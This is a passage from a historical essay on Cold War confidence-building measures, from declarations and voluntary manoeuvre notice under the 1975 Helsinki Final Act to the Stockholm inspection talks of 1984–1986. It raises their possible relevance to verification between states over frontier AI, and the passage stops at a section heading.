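# From declarations to verification: Cold War confidence-building and frontier AI

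## The fear of surprise attack and the basic terms of confidence-building

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are agreed steps that make a state's military or technical activity more predictable to its rivals without limiting its capabilities. Governments developed them furthest in Cold War Europe. Between 1975 and 1992, the members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, along with a dozen countries outside both alliances, moved from voluntary to compulsory notice of military manoeuvres, then to inspections on demand, and finally to treaties limiting military forces.

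Researchers now ask whether something similar could work for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop that the AI company OpenAI ran with the University of California, Berkeley, proposes measures including crisis hotlines and the sharing of incident reports. It also acknowledges that states are often reluctant to join security agreements that expose too much about their capabilities. So far governments have mostly issued declarations about AI. It is unclear whether rivals, above all the United States and China, could move on to notice, observation and inspection, as the Europeans did.

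### Manoeuvres as cover, and as false alarm

NATO and the Warsaw Pact kept large armies facing each other in central Europe, and armies have to train. To exercise a division, commanders move it out of barracks with its tanks, fuel and field headquarters, much as they would before an invasion. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, wrote a history of the early confidence-building measures for the OSCE, the European security organisation that now oversees their successors. He starts from the worry that recurrent large exercises could serve to launch a surprise attack or to prepare a big offensive at short notice.

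It had happened in 1968, when Soviet leaders were alarmed by the liberal reforms of Alexander Dubček, the Communist Party leader in Czechoslovakia, a Warsaw Pact member. From June they ran a series of exercises that, according to the CIA's *Strategic Warning and The Role of Intelligence*, were meant to mask a build-up against the country. Šumava, a command-post exercise, took place inside Czechoslovakia from 20 to 30 June. For Niemen, a supply exercise that began on 23 July, Soviet commanders recalled reservists, took transport from the civilian economy and mobilised forces from Latvia to Ukraine. Skyshield, an air-defence exercise, ended on 20 August, and the invasion began in the early hours of the next day.

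In Radio Prague International's *It still impacts Czech opinion on Russia*, the Czech military historian Daniel Povolný dates the pattern even earlier, to May, when at least seven Soviet and two Polish divisions gathered on the border under the guise of an exercise. He infers that this was a first attempt at the invasion. The CIA history dates the Soviet decision to intervene to 18 August. If so, even the leaders in Moscow did not know for most of the summer whether their troops would be used to invade.

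Secrecy was only part of the problem. By the end of July American intelligence had ample evidence that the Pact had mobilised, and nearly 40 Soviet divisions were on the move, yet most analysts still expected restraint. Czech troops had even taken part in the Šumava exercise. A rule requiring advance notice of exercises would have given Czechoslovakia little new information, and it would still have had no way to find out what the troops were for.

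The opposite mistake is to see an attack in a harmless exercise, though the usual example is disputed. In November 1983 NATO staffs held Able Archer 83, a command-post exercise that rehearsed the launch of nuclear weapons. A presidential intelligence board concluded, in a review published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, that Soviet military leaders may have seriously feared a real attack under cover of the exercise. The historian Simon Miles rejects this in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, drawing on the archives of former Warsaw Pact states. He argues that Soviet leaders never thought Able Archer masked a first strike, and that RYaN, the Soviet project for detecting one, was years from being operational. The National Security Archive also has Soviet documents that support the board's conclusion, including Politburo-level warnings about the risk of war from NATO's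 exercises that autumn.

So historians with many of the files open still disagree about what one side made of the other's exercise. Officials in 1983 had far less to go on. (Able Archer also involved staffs and messages more than soldiers in the field, so a notice rule that counts troops would hardly have touched it.)

### The states around the table

Governments took up the problem at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which opened in Helsinki in July 1973 and became the OSCE in 1995. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986) lists 35 participants: the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania. By then sixteen of them belonged to NATO, seven to the Warsaw Pact and twelve to neither. Those of the twelve that mattered most in military talks, such as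 Sweden, Finland, Austria, Switzerland and Yugoslavia, were known as neutral and non-aligned states. They had their own reasons to care about who was holding military exercises near their borders, and because the conference worked by consensus, the two alliances could not settle matters without them.

### One manoeuvre, from declaration to verification

The vocabulary of confidence-building is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose the Soviet army plans an exercise in Byelorussia with two divisions and 20,000 troops, starting on 15 October 1988. By then, the CSCE states were working under the rules they had agreed at Stockholm in 1986.

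Soviet leaders might begin by announcing that they will never use force against a neighbour. That is a *declaration*, a public statement of principles or intentions that provides no means of checking conduct. It may be sincere, but a NATO officer watching the two divisions leave barracks learns nothing from it. The Stockholm text has nineteen numbered paragraphs of declarations, on refraining from force, human rights, terrorism and related matters, before its first measure.

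A promise, whatever its content, is *politically binding* if states undertake to keep it but it is not a treaty enforceable under international law. The Stockholm measures were politically binding. If Soviet officials did not announce the October exercise, they would break their word to 34 other governments. Those governments could protest or stop announcing their own exercises, but they could not claim the breach of a treaty.

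*Notification* means telling other parties about a defined activity, in advance or as it happens. The *threshold* is the size or level of activity at which a duty begins to apply. For this kind of exercise it is 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and the Byelorussian exercise is above it. The exercise also falls within the *zone of application*, the territory in which the measures apply. Soviet diplomats must therefore write to every other participating state at least 42 days ahead, by 3 September, giving the exercise's purpose, dates and area, and the numbers of troops and tanks. The NATO officer can now compare this information with what the satellites show, though it is still only the Soviet Union's account of its own exercise.

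*Observation* means that invited foreign representatives attend a notified activity and follow the host's programme. The host had to invite observers if the activity involved 17,000 or more troops, and each state could send two. The hosts drove the observers around, briefed them daily with maps and let them watch the main combat units. They also inspected and approved the observers' binoculars, and did not have to show them restricted sites. A foreign officer could get a fair impression of whether 20,000 men were rehearsing a defence or loading live ammunition, but only from what he saw on a route the hosts had chosen.

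*Inspection* at least partly removes that choice. It is a visit that another party demands in order to check compliance, under agreed rules of access. If American satellites detect what looks like 45,000 troops where the notice listed 20,000, the United States can name the area and ask for entry. Within a yearly quota, Soviet officials have to agree, and they have 24 hours to reply. Up to four inspectors may enter the country within 36 hours of the request. They then have 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both, with their own cameras. The two governments may disagree about whether the suspicion was reasonable, but this cannot delay the visit. Soviet escorts accompany the inspectors throughout, and some sensitive points stay closed.

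*Verification* is the process of gathering evidence and judging whether a state is keeping its commitment. Analysts in Washington or Bonn would compare the inspectors' report with the written notice, the observers' impressions and data from *national technical means*, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote monitoring. Each government would then reach its own judgment, because the Stockholm rules created no body to rule on compliance. Inspection provides evidence for verification, but a government may well reach a judgment without it.

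In 1984, the states began to negotiate measures of this stricter sort, which were militarily significant as well as politically binding and verifiable. These were called *confidence- and security-building measures* (CSBMs).

These measures leave the two divisions with all their tanks, whereas arms control limits or cuts the forces and weapons that states hold. A CBM limits surprise and misreading. *Building Confidence and Security in Europe* (Ben-Horin, Darilek and colleagues, 1986) identifies three core aims behind the American and NATO proposals: to make surprise attack less likely, to reduce misunderstanding and miscalculation, and to inhibit the use of military threats for political intimidation. The two fields overlap in places. The Stockholm rules barred exercises of more than 75,000 troops unless the state had announced them well over a year ahead, which restricted what an army could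 do at short notice but not its size.

The rules cannot stop a government from attacking, whether it ignores them or gives proper notice first, but they can give its neighbours some warning. Announcing the exercise gives them six weeks to prepare, while saying nothing means that the first sighting of unannounced divisions will raise an alarm. This gain is modest, and it depends on someone being able to observe the troops.

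### Who would be allowed to look, 1955–1972

Both superpowers wanted protection against surprise attack well before the CSCE existed, but each found it difficult to let the other side observe it. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, credits the Soviet Union with first proposing specific safeguards, in 1954.

At the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower made the offer that became known as Open Skies. His *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955) proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and then open their territory to each other's photographic aircraft. At the buffet afterwards, the Soviet party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was "100 percent negative", according to the American diplomat Charles Bohlen's *Memorandum of the Conversation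 at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955). Khrushchev argued that overflights would only confirm the fragments that both intelligence services already had. He said the right course was to reduce armaments, and that Eisenhower's plan would leave them as they were or even let them grow. Eisenhower suggested to Marshal Georgy Zhukov that during the war he would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Both Soviets replied that this was true in wartime.

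John Foster Dulles (1955), in *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, reported the same objection to Washington, that the Soviets saw the proposal as an extension of existing intelligence work. The Soviets had some reason to think so, because the United States was already developing the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, when Eisenhower spoke. The Secretary's brother Allen, who ran the CIA, later told senators in *Statement by Mr. Allen W. Dulles to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* that work on the aircraft pressed ahead after the Soviet refusal. The military liaison missions that the victors of 1945 had posted to one another's zones in Germany were another example. Darilek (1998), in *East–West Confidence-Building*, notes that all parties soon used them to collect military intelligence. In 1968 the Western missions in East Germany were among the best sources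 on the build-up around Czechoslovakia, so the same visits could serve as both espionage and early warning.

Soviet leaders were open to some kinds of inspection. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Khrushchev urged Eisenhower to accept a Soviet plan from that May for ground control posts at places such as main roads and airfields. The plan was part of a larger disarmament scheme, and Soviet negotiators kept insisting on that connection.

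Experts from ten countries met in Geneva on 10 November 1958 to discuss the prevention of surprise attack, but they never agreed on an agenda. Soviet radio commentary collected by the CIA (1958) shows that on the opening day the Soviet side wanted to talk about disarmament and foreign bases, while the chief American delegate kept to technical questions. When the meeting broke up on 18 December, the Soviet deputy foreign minister Vassily Kuznetsov told reporters that the West had wanted control posts on Soviet soil to gather military information. He said the West had turned the conference "into a means of preparing a surprise attack" (The Press, *Conference at Geneva*, 1958).

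This was partly propaganda, but an American delegate had come to have much the same fear about his own country's forces. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, the chemist George Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that he had grown more worried as the talks went on. An inspection system would reveal where American striking forces were, how ready they were and what protected them. If it then failed to give warning, the Soviets would have a large advantage, especially now that missiles had cut the time available. He and his colleagues concluded, much as Khrushchev had argued over the buffet, that inspection made sense only together with limits on arms, because inspectors would then have ample time to check an agreed level of forces and nobody's safety would depend on a split-second alert.

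The Soviet view of inspection as spying therefore rested on a real military problem, even if a closed society had more to hide. The view persisted for decades. According to the U.S. Department of State, the Soviet Union first signaled at Stockholm in the late summer of 1986 that it was willing to accept on-site inspection, thirty-one years after the Open Skies proposal.

Advance notice of military movements was less contentious than access for foreign inspectors. The United States included notice of movements and manoeuvres in a disarmament plan in 1961. In July 1962 Soviet negotiators added notice of substantial movements to their own plan, but only as part of the whole package. The agreements the two governments signed in the following decade did not require them to admit foreigners to their bases. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, they agreed on 20 June 1963 to set up a direct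 communications link, the hotline, with each government running the part on its own territory. Kennedy (1963) called it a first step towards reducing the risk of war by accident or miscalculation, and American officials used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to explain fleet movements in the Mediterranean. The nuclear test ban of summer 1963 also did not involve inspectors.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 came closest to the later measures on land. American and Soviet warships had been bumping one another, and aircraft had been making mock attacks. The two navies agreed to keep their distance, stop simulating attacks, give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, and meet every year to review incidents. The FAS account notes that the agreement did not restrict the size or weapons of either fleet. In 1985 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were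 "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. He gave no figures there and had an interest in defending the agreement, but he also opposed lenient deals with Moscow. Compliance was easier to check at sea than on land, because a captain could see from the bridge whether the other ship was following the rules, while observing a Soviet division in Byelorussia up close required Soviet permission.

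## The Helsinki Final Act and the years of voluntary notice, 1973–1983

Europe's first common rules on notice of manoeuvres were a small part of a larger bargain at the CSCE. Soviet leaders wanted the other governments to accept the postwar borders, and Western governments wanted commitments on human rights in return. Smaller states, particularly those outside the alliances, also pressed for military measures.

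### Borders in exchange for human rights

Soviet diplomats first asked for a European security conference in 1954, when Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov proposed a fifty-year treaty among European states, with the United States as an observer. Western governments rejected the proposal. Leonid Brezhnev, by then the Soviet party leader, revived the idea in 1966, and the Warsaw Pact formally proposed a conference in March 1969, seven months after its troops had invaded Czechoslovakia. *The Helsinki Process* (Fry, 1993) attributes three aims to the Soviet leadership: more influence in Western Europe, acceptance of the borders of central and eastern Europe, and some control over the growing contacts between its allies and the West.

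A conference that produced only declarations would have largely satisfied the Soviet Union. *The CSCE up to the End of the Cold War* (Mutz, 2016) explains that a declaration tends to confirm things as they are, whatever its wording. Western leaders would be accepting East Germany's frontier simply by sitting down with its government as an equal. This made most Western governments wary, because they had spent two decades treating the division of Europe as provisional. They now had to choose between blocking the conference, getting through it unharmed and using it for their own ends.

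The West Europeans saw the most to gain from taking part in the conference. In December 1969 NATO ministers told the Warsaw Pact that exchanges would achieve more if people, ideas and information could move more freely between East and West. Henry Kissinger, who directed American foreign policy for much of this period, cared more about arms talks. According to Fry, he was ready to trade a strong American position at the conference for Soviet concessions elsewhere. At the Moscow summit in May 1972, the Soviets reluctantly agreed to talks on reducing forces in central Europe, and the Americans reluctantly agreed to the conference. The talks on forces opened in Vienna in October 1973, and only members of the two alliances took part.

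The CSCE negotiators worked on their text for about two years. Once the Western delegations had accepted that frontiers were inviolable, the Soviet side gave way on human contacts, including the reunification of divided families. Both concessions are in the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975). Its ten principles include the inviolability of all frontiers in Europe, respect for human rights, and non-intervention in internal affairs. States may still change frontiers peacefully and by agreement, which kept German reunification possible. The principles of human rights and non-intervention soon came into conflict. According to NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1982), Czechoslovak officials regularly invoked non-intervention to fend off Western complaints about human rights.

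### Who wanted the military measures

According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), negotiators at first included confidence-building in the Final Act to justify the word "security" in the conference's title, while the main military questions went to talks in Vienna.

The neutral and non-aligned states had no seat in Vienna. Darilek writes that they resented this and insisted that the CSCE's security chapter contain more than principles. He adds that neither superpower really welcomed the measures. The American briefing paper for the Helsinki summit, now in the Ford Library, gives a similar account. It describes the measures as "modest but significant" and notes that the smaller European countries had urged them.

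NATO's *Draft Study on Confidence Building Measures* (1979) gives the alliance more of the credit. By this account, the allies decided in 1972 to add concrete measures to an agenda item that was otherwise "purely political and declaratory", to expose Soviet military pressure on other European states and strengthen the independence of the East Europeans. The accounts are compatible if the neutrals and NATO's European members together pushed for the measures and the Americans went along.

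NATO's own ambitions were limited. The allies deliberately left out any measure that would restrict military activity or hamper their plans for reinforcing Europe. They chose measures that they could check "without onerous requirement for verification". So in the early 1970s the West was not asking for inspection at the CSCE either, although it had done so elsewhere in 1955 and 1958.

Soviet negotiators would have preferred troop reductions to come before confidence-building. According to SIPRI, they were also reluctant because the full Western proposals would have made it much harder for the Soviet Union to put military pressure on its more restive allies.

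### Why the Final Act is not a treaty

Thirty-five leaders signed the Final Act in Helsinki on 1 August 1975. It is only politically binding. Fry describes it as a set of principles of behaviour and notes that it lacks the terms for withdrawal or renegotiation that one would expect in a treaty.

The Soviet Union had the most to gain from fixing the frontiers in law, but several Western governments, for political reasons, could not allow it. West German leaders accepted that the conference would confirm the status quo symbolically, but according to Mutz they did not want it to have the finality of a peace treaty. In the United States, émigré groups from Eastern Europe accused President Gerald Ford of signing away Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which the Soviet Union had annexed in 1940. The *Wall Street Journal* published an editorial headlined "Jerry, Don't Go". Ford replied that the United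 States had never recognised the annexation and was not doing so now. He would have found that harder to say about a treaty, which would also have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

The Final Act was not legally binding, so its provisions on borders, human rights and the notice of manoeuvres did not become international law. Soviet negotiators still insisted on a clause recognising that notification "rests upon a voluntary basis", a result SIPRI calls "double voluntariness". In the same preamble, each state accepts a responsibility to carry out the measure, so a government that sent an incomplete notice and its critics could both cite the text in their support.

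### Twenty-one days and 25,000 troops

The core of the military section is a measure under which states "will notify" all the others of major manoeuvres "exceeding a total of 25,000 troops", counting amphibious and airborne troops. States give notice through diplomatic channels at least 21 days before the start, or at the earliest opportunity if commanders arrange the manoeuvre less than 21 days ahead. The notice has to include the manoeuvre's name, if there is one, its general purpose, the states involved, the types and numerical strength of the forces, the area and the approximate dates.

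The zone of application covered the whole European territory of most participants, along with the adjoining sea and air space. For states whose land extended beyond Europe, which meant the Soviet Union and Turkey, it covered only a strip 250 kilometres deep along their frontiers with other European participants. Even there, they did not have to give notice where the strip also bordered a non-European country outside the conference. Soviet commanders could therefore assemble an army of any size around Moscow without telling anyone, while West German commanders had to announce every large manoeuvre anywhere in their country. An exercise of 20,000 troops in Byelorussia, which the later Stockholm rules would have covered, required no notice in 1975.

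The section's other provisions are weaker. States "may also notify" smaller manoeuvres, especially those near a neighbour's territory. They may notify major military movements "at their own discretion". The Final Act does not define a movement, but the term refers to a transfer of troops from one place to another outside an exercise, such as the reinforcement of a border. A worried neighbour would most want notice of these movements, but the negotiators could agree only to study the matter further.

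States also agreed to invite observers, but "voluntarily and on a bilateral basis", so a state that gave notice of a manoeuvre did not have to invite anyone to it. The host chose which countries to invite, how many observers they could send and what those observers would see. The Final Act set out no procedure for checking a notice and gave states no right to ask questions about one.

### The record to 1979

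Soviet officials were proud of the measures at first, or at least wanted to seem so. In his Helsinki speech the day before the signing, Brezhnev spoke of supplementing political relaxation with military relaxation, according to an American cable published by Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive. The Soviet news agency TASS then gave nearly a page of its four-and-a-half-page summary of the Final Act to confidence-building.

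NATO governments sent their first notices before the end of August 1975. One was for Deep Express, a manoeuvre in Turkish Thrace and the Aegean. Between 6,000 and 7,000 British troops took part, according to Hansard (1975), the record of the British Parliament. The NATO study of 1979 contains the fullest count of notices from the signing of the Final Act to early 1979.

| | NATO | Warsaw Pact | Neutral and non-aligned states, with Spain |
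|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvres above 25,000 troops notified | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Smaller manoeuvres notified | 15 | 2 | 7 |
| Large manoeuvres with observers invited | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Smaller manoeuvres with observers invited | 6 | 0 | most |
| Usual quality of the notice | ample | poor | adequate |

By this count, every participating state had announced all its manoeuvres above the threshold. The Soviet Union even gave notice of one in the Caucasus in September 1978, outside the area where notice was required. NATO officials wrote the paper and had reason to judge their own side generously. But it was confidential, so they had little to gain by crediting the Warsaw Pact with full compliance if they doubted it.

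The alliances differed in what they did beyond the minimum. Western states gave 21 to 34 days' notice of large manoeuvres and often described the air and naval support and the links to other exercises. Warsaw Pact states gave 21 days' notice and little detail. Hungary issued the Pact's two voluntary notices, both in 1976, one a day before the manoeuvre and the other on the day itself.

Observers at some Western manoeuvres had 40 hours in the field, with briefings, mobile observation posts and a chance to talk to the troops. Those at Warsaw Pact manoeuvres often had a few hours, could not move around freely, and watched staged demonstrations. Early on, Pact governments mostly invited the countries nearest to the manoeuvre. NATO officials linked this to a Soviet argument in the negotiations that only neighbours needed reassurance. Until the second half of 1977, Pact members also declined every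 invitation to Western manoeuvres, perhaps to avoid seeming to approve of exercises that their newspapers denounced.

Soviet practice then improved a little, but only briefly. Soviet officers accepted a Western invitation for the first time, and the Soviet Union invited more NATO countries to manoeuvres on its own soil, though not to its manoeuvres in East Germany or Czechoslovakia. Hansard's *Warsaw Pact Manoeuvres Observers* records that the British defence ministry sent three observers to Warsaw Pact manoeuvres under the Final Act, two in 1978 and one in 1979. In July 1984, a minister told Parliament that the Pact had not invited NATO observers to a major manoeuvre since 1979 (Hansard, 1984).

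Neither side was keen to announce movements, and by early 1979 no government had done so, although some NATO notices mentioned troop movements connected with a manoeuvre. Every year, in an operation known as Reforger, the United States practised sending troops to reinforce West Germany. NATO's study lists Reforger 75 among the manoeuvres notified in 1975, with 32 days' notice. A post on the same blog, Unredacted's *Tanks participating in the Reforger 83 "military movement"* (2014), argues that from 1976 American officials classed the deployment as a movement, which they did not have to announce, and that they probably still did so in 1983, when it involved 40,000 troops. The claim about 1983 is an inference, because the government had not yet released the relevant cables. The 1976 decision would fit NATO's earlier determination to keep its reinforcement plans free of restrictions.

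The neutral and non-aligned states also kept some military information secret. Swiss delegates said they could not announce smaller manoeuvres for reasons of territorial security. Romania, the Warsaw Pact member most vocal in favour of confidence-building, had neither notified a manoeuvre nor accepted an invitation to observe one.

### Stalemate at Belgrade, 1977–1978

The Final Act committed the signatories to meet again and review how they had carried it out. Without that provision, governments could have left the military section as it stood. The section's last paragraph mentions that experience "could lead to developing and enlarging measures". At the first follow-up meeting, which opened in Belgrade in October 1977, Western, neutral and Romanian delegates argued that this wording gave them a mandate to improve the rules.

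Delegates brought three sets of proposals. The Western set would have extended notice to smaller manoeuvres and to military movements, required fuller information and set standards for the treatment of observers. The neutral and non-aligned states, acting as a formal group for the first time, wanted notice of several smaller manoeuvres held close together in time and place, since a government could otherwise divide a large force into exercises that each fell below the threshold. Western delegates objected that this wording was too vague to apply. Romania proposed, among other things, a ban on new foreign military bases.

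Apart from the Romanians, the Eastern delegates refused to negotiate on any of this. They said that two years of experience was too little, that any extension would amend the Final Act, and that it depended on progress in détente. They suspected that the West wanted fuller notices for intelligence purposes. Khrushchev had made the same objection to Open Skies in 1955. They also held that Western proposals on observers infringed the host's right to decide whom to invite and how to receive them, and the Final Act supported them on that point.

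The Soviet delegation proposed a treaty against the first use of nuclear weapons, a ban on enlarging the alliances, an extension of confidence-building to the southern Mediterranean, and a ceiling of 50,000 or 60,000 troops on manoeuvres. Some Western delegations were prepared to consider the ceiling in return for real concessions, but others refused to discuss it. According to NATO's study, only Western countries then held manoeuvres of that size, so the ceiling would have restricted only the West.

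The same study compares the debate to two conferences in one room, with an East European speaking about disarmament and "the right to love" while other delegates discussed notification. The Eastern side mocked the West for its interest in technical matters such as binoculars for observers. The delegates could not agree even on a meeting of experts, and the talks ended in March 1978 with the military section unchanged. They agreed to meet again in Madrid in 1980.

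### Poland and Zapad-81

In August 1980 striking workers in Poland won the right to form an independent trade union, Solidarity, and the Soviet and other Warsaw Pact governments began to press the Polish authorities to suppress it. These governments applied pressure partly through military exercises, as they had in Czechoslovakia in 1968.

The Pact announced one large manoeuvre that August in the ordinary way, an exercise of about 40,000 troops in East Germany and nearby parts of the Baltic. According to a CIA document (1983), the Soviet General Staff also scheduled an exercise named Soyuz-80 to begin on 9 December 1980, as cover for an intervention in Poland by fifteen divisions. The Soviets cancelled it on 6 or 7 December, during a meeting of the Pact's leaders.

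Soyuz-81 followed in March and April 1981, on Polish territory, with forces from four Warsaw Pact armies. SIPRI records that the Pact gave no notice of it, on the ground that it did not exceed 25,000 troops. No other government had the right to count them. In a report that May, NATO (1981) treated the military preparations in and around Poland as an implicit violation of the Final Act, citing its principles on the threat of force, non-intervention and self-determination, which gave stronger grounds for complaint than its specific rules on manoeuvres.

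The Soviet Union held its largest exercise of the crisis in September. Soviet diplomats gave notice of Zapad-81 (*zapad* is Russian for "west") on 14 August, exactly 21 days before it began. The notice gave its location as the Baltic Sea and the Byelorussian and Baltic military districts, an area that SIPRI puts at about the size of Poland. According to NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1981), the notice left out the number of troops and the types of units, and Western diplomats asked the foreign and defence ministries in Moscow for these details but did not get them. SIPRI adds that the notice also omitted the exercise's name, which the Soviet press later published. According to Hansard (1982), the British government told Parliament in February 1982 that Soviet press reports suggested about 100,000 troops, four times the threshold, and that the Soviet Union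 had invited no observers.

Soviet officials gave no explanation when Western governments asked for one, so the Soviet case has to be inferred from what those officials did and from what Eastern delegates had argued at Belgrade. The case would be that the Soviet Union had announced the exercise on time, that the host could decide whether to invite observers, that fuller information would only help Western intelligence, and that the measure was voluntary anyway. The argument about observers is sound, because the Final Act left invitations entirely to the inviting state. The argument about troop numbers is much weaker, because numerical strength is among the items that a notification "will contain". Only the clause about a voluntary basis could excuse the omission, and if it did, a government could leave out anything it liked.

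The Soviet press printed a figure that Soviet diplomats would not give, so a wish to keep the total secret cannot have been the whole reason for their refusal. If the exercise was partly meant to frighten the Poles, publicity served that purpose, and answering Western questions did not. SIPRI similarly concludes from the Polish crisis as a whole that a government could use the Helsinki procedures to threaten a neighbour as easily as to reassure one. The exercise is also hard to reconcile with the Soviet proposal at Belgrade for a ceiling of 50,000 or 60,000 troops.

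Polish leaders imposed martial law themselves on 13 December 1981, and the invasion never came. Warsaw Pact notices did not improve. Bulgaria gave 21 days' notice of Shield 82, a manoeuvre of about 60,000 troops in September 1982. In a report that November, NATO complained that the notice lacked details about the participating countries, the forces and the area. NATO's military attachés in Sofia received a briefing at the defence ministry but were not invited to watch. The Pact continued to give notice of exercises. Hansard (1987) mentions one in 1984, held partly in East Germany, for which the Pact again declared 60,000 troops. SIPRI judged that the Soviet bloc's conduct in the decade to 1985 was formally correct but did little to build confidence.

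This record does not support the idea that regular notices would make rivals trust each other more. Sending notices did become routine, and even the Polish crisis did not stop it. The Soviet government also still accepted, at least in principle, that its manoeuvres were a legitimate concern of other states. NATO officials had recognised this in 1979 as an important advance, given how secretive the Warsaw Pact's armies were, although they thought it too early to tell whether confidence had grown.

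### The Madrid mandate, 1980–1983

France, which had stayed out of the force talks in Vienna, provided the way out of the Belgrade stalemate. In 1978 it proposed a new conference on disarmament in Europe, covering a zone from the Atlantic to the Urals. The first phase would deal with confidence-building measures, and force reductions would come later. Soviet leaders had always wanted to talk about disarmament, but the proposal required them to give up the 250-kilometre strip.

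Brezhnev accepted the wider zone in February 1981, on condition that Western states also extended it on their side. All of Western Europe was already inside the zone, so the only places left to add were the Atlantic and North America, and the United States did not want to announce its naval movements or its exercises at home.

The second follow-up meeting had opened in Madrid in November 1980, less than a year after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it lasted almost three years. Western delegates used it to denounce the treatment of dissidents and, from the end of 1981, martial law in Poland. Eastern delegates tried to steer the discussion from past conduct to new proposals. Most of them now wanted the security conference, however, which gave the West something to trade. The document that the 35 states adopted in September 1983 repeated the Helsinki bargain on a smaller scale, combining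 a mandate for the conference with further meetings in Ottawa on human rights and in Bern on human contacts.

The mandate set four conditions that any measures would have to meet, but it contained no measures itself. Each condition addressed a weakness in the Helsinki rules.

The mandate required measures to be *militarily significant*, meaning that they should affect what an army could do without warning. The Helsinki threshold was so high that the Warsaw Pact had announced only nine large manoeuvres in three and a half years, and Soyuz-81 could take place during a crisis without notice. Troop movements had not been covered at all. The mandate did not set a lower threshold, which left room for disagreement. Soviet diplomats would keep arguing for broad pledges on the use of force, while NATO wanted notice of much smaller activities.

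Measures also had to be *politically binding*. As in 1975, they would not be legally binding, but a government could no longer cite a "voluntary basis" for withholding a number or declining to invite observers.

The most novel condition was that the measures be *verifiable*. In 1975 nobody at the CSCE had secured a way to check notices, and NATO had not wanted an onerous one. After Soyuz-81 the need was clear, because a threshold of 25,000 troops is of little use if only the host can count them. SIPRI reports the condition as verifiable "when possible", and the mandate did not mention inspectors. Soviet negotiators could therefore sign the mandate in 1983 and still maintain that satellites and consultations were enough, as they did at Stockholm until 1986.

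Finally, measures had to be *applicable to the whole of Europe*. For the Soviet Union, this moved the boundary from 250 kilometres inside its western frontier to the Ural Mountains, roughly 2,000 kilometres further east. The U.S. Department of State calls the extension a significant step. The Soviet Union got rather little at sea in return. The zone included the adjoining sea area and air space, but naval and air activities there would count only if they were part of activities on land in Europe and affected European security. American fleets could still exercise in the Atlantic without notice, and North America stayed outside the zone.

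## Stockholm, 1984–1986: how the Soviet Union came to accept inspection

The conference opened in Stockholm on 17 January 1984, when East and West were holding almost no other arms talks. Soviet delegations had walked out of negotiations in Geneva and Vienna after the United States began stationing Pershing missiles in Western Europe. The Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks* described the opening speech by Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, as a "blistering Cold War attack" on the West.

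In *Дипломат, переговорщик, учёный* ("Diplomat, Negotiator, Scholar"), Oleg Grinevsky recalls that his instructions as head of the Soviet delegation called for nothing but abuse. He told Gromyko it would be better to leave than to turn all of Europe against the Soviet Union. Gromyko replied that Stockholm was the only light at the end of the tunnel, and that Grinevsky's job was to keep it from going out.

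### NATO's measures and the Soviet declarations

Seven days into the conference, the sixteen NATO members proposed six measures. The text and history published by the U.S. Department of State show how much of the package the conference adopted.

| NATO's proposal, January 1984 | What the conference adopted, September 1986 |
|---|---|
| Exchange of information on the organisation and location of forces | Nothing |
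| Annual forecasts of activities that require notice | Annual calendars, with earlier notice of the largest activities |
| 45 days' notice of exercises, at much lower thresholds than in 1975 | 42 days' notice, from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Observers at every notified activity | Observers from 17,000 troops |
| On-site inspection | Inspection without right of refusal, up to three a year in each state |
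| Better means of communication | Ordinary diplomatic channels |

The Soviet Union and its allies mostly proposed declarations: a treaty on the non-use of force, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, nuclear-weapon-free zones, a ban on chemical weapons in Europe and cuts in military budgets. Robert Barry, who headed the American delegation by the end of the talks, called these proposals "shopworn" in October 1986 testimony to the US Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, which monitors the CSCE (*Implementation of the Helsinki Accords*, 1986). He also objected that nobody could verify them.

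The Soviet negotiators' more practical request was for notice of air and naval exercises that were not part of any exercise on land. NATO's package dealt mainly with armies. The Soviet Union had the largest army in Europe, whereas NATO relied heavily on ships and aircraft to reinforce the continent from across the Atlantic, so the Soviets had some reason to think the package one-sided. NATO refused to discuss the request because the Madrid mandate covered air and naval activity only where it formed part of activity on land.

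The neutral and non-aligned states wanted to limit exercises as well as announce them. They proposed that no exercise should exceed five times the notification threshold or last more than 17 days. With a threshold of 10,000 troops, the ceiling would have been 50,000. The Americans rejected this, arguing as NATO had at Belgrade that only Western armies regularly held exercises of that size. But they saw that forecasts could have a similar effect, since a government that had to announce its largest exercises far in advance could not hold one at short notice.

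For about eighteen months, the delegations argued over whether the conference should produce declarations or concrete measures. At the end of 1985 they formed working groups to draft a text, under an informal agreement that left out the Soviet proposals on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and budgets. That November, President Ronald Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, held their first summit in Geneva, which gave the Stockholm talks some political support. Inspection was still the main obstacle.

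### The decision in Moscow

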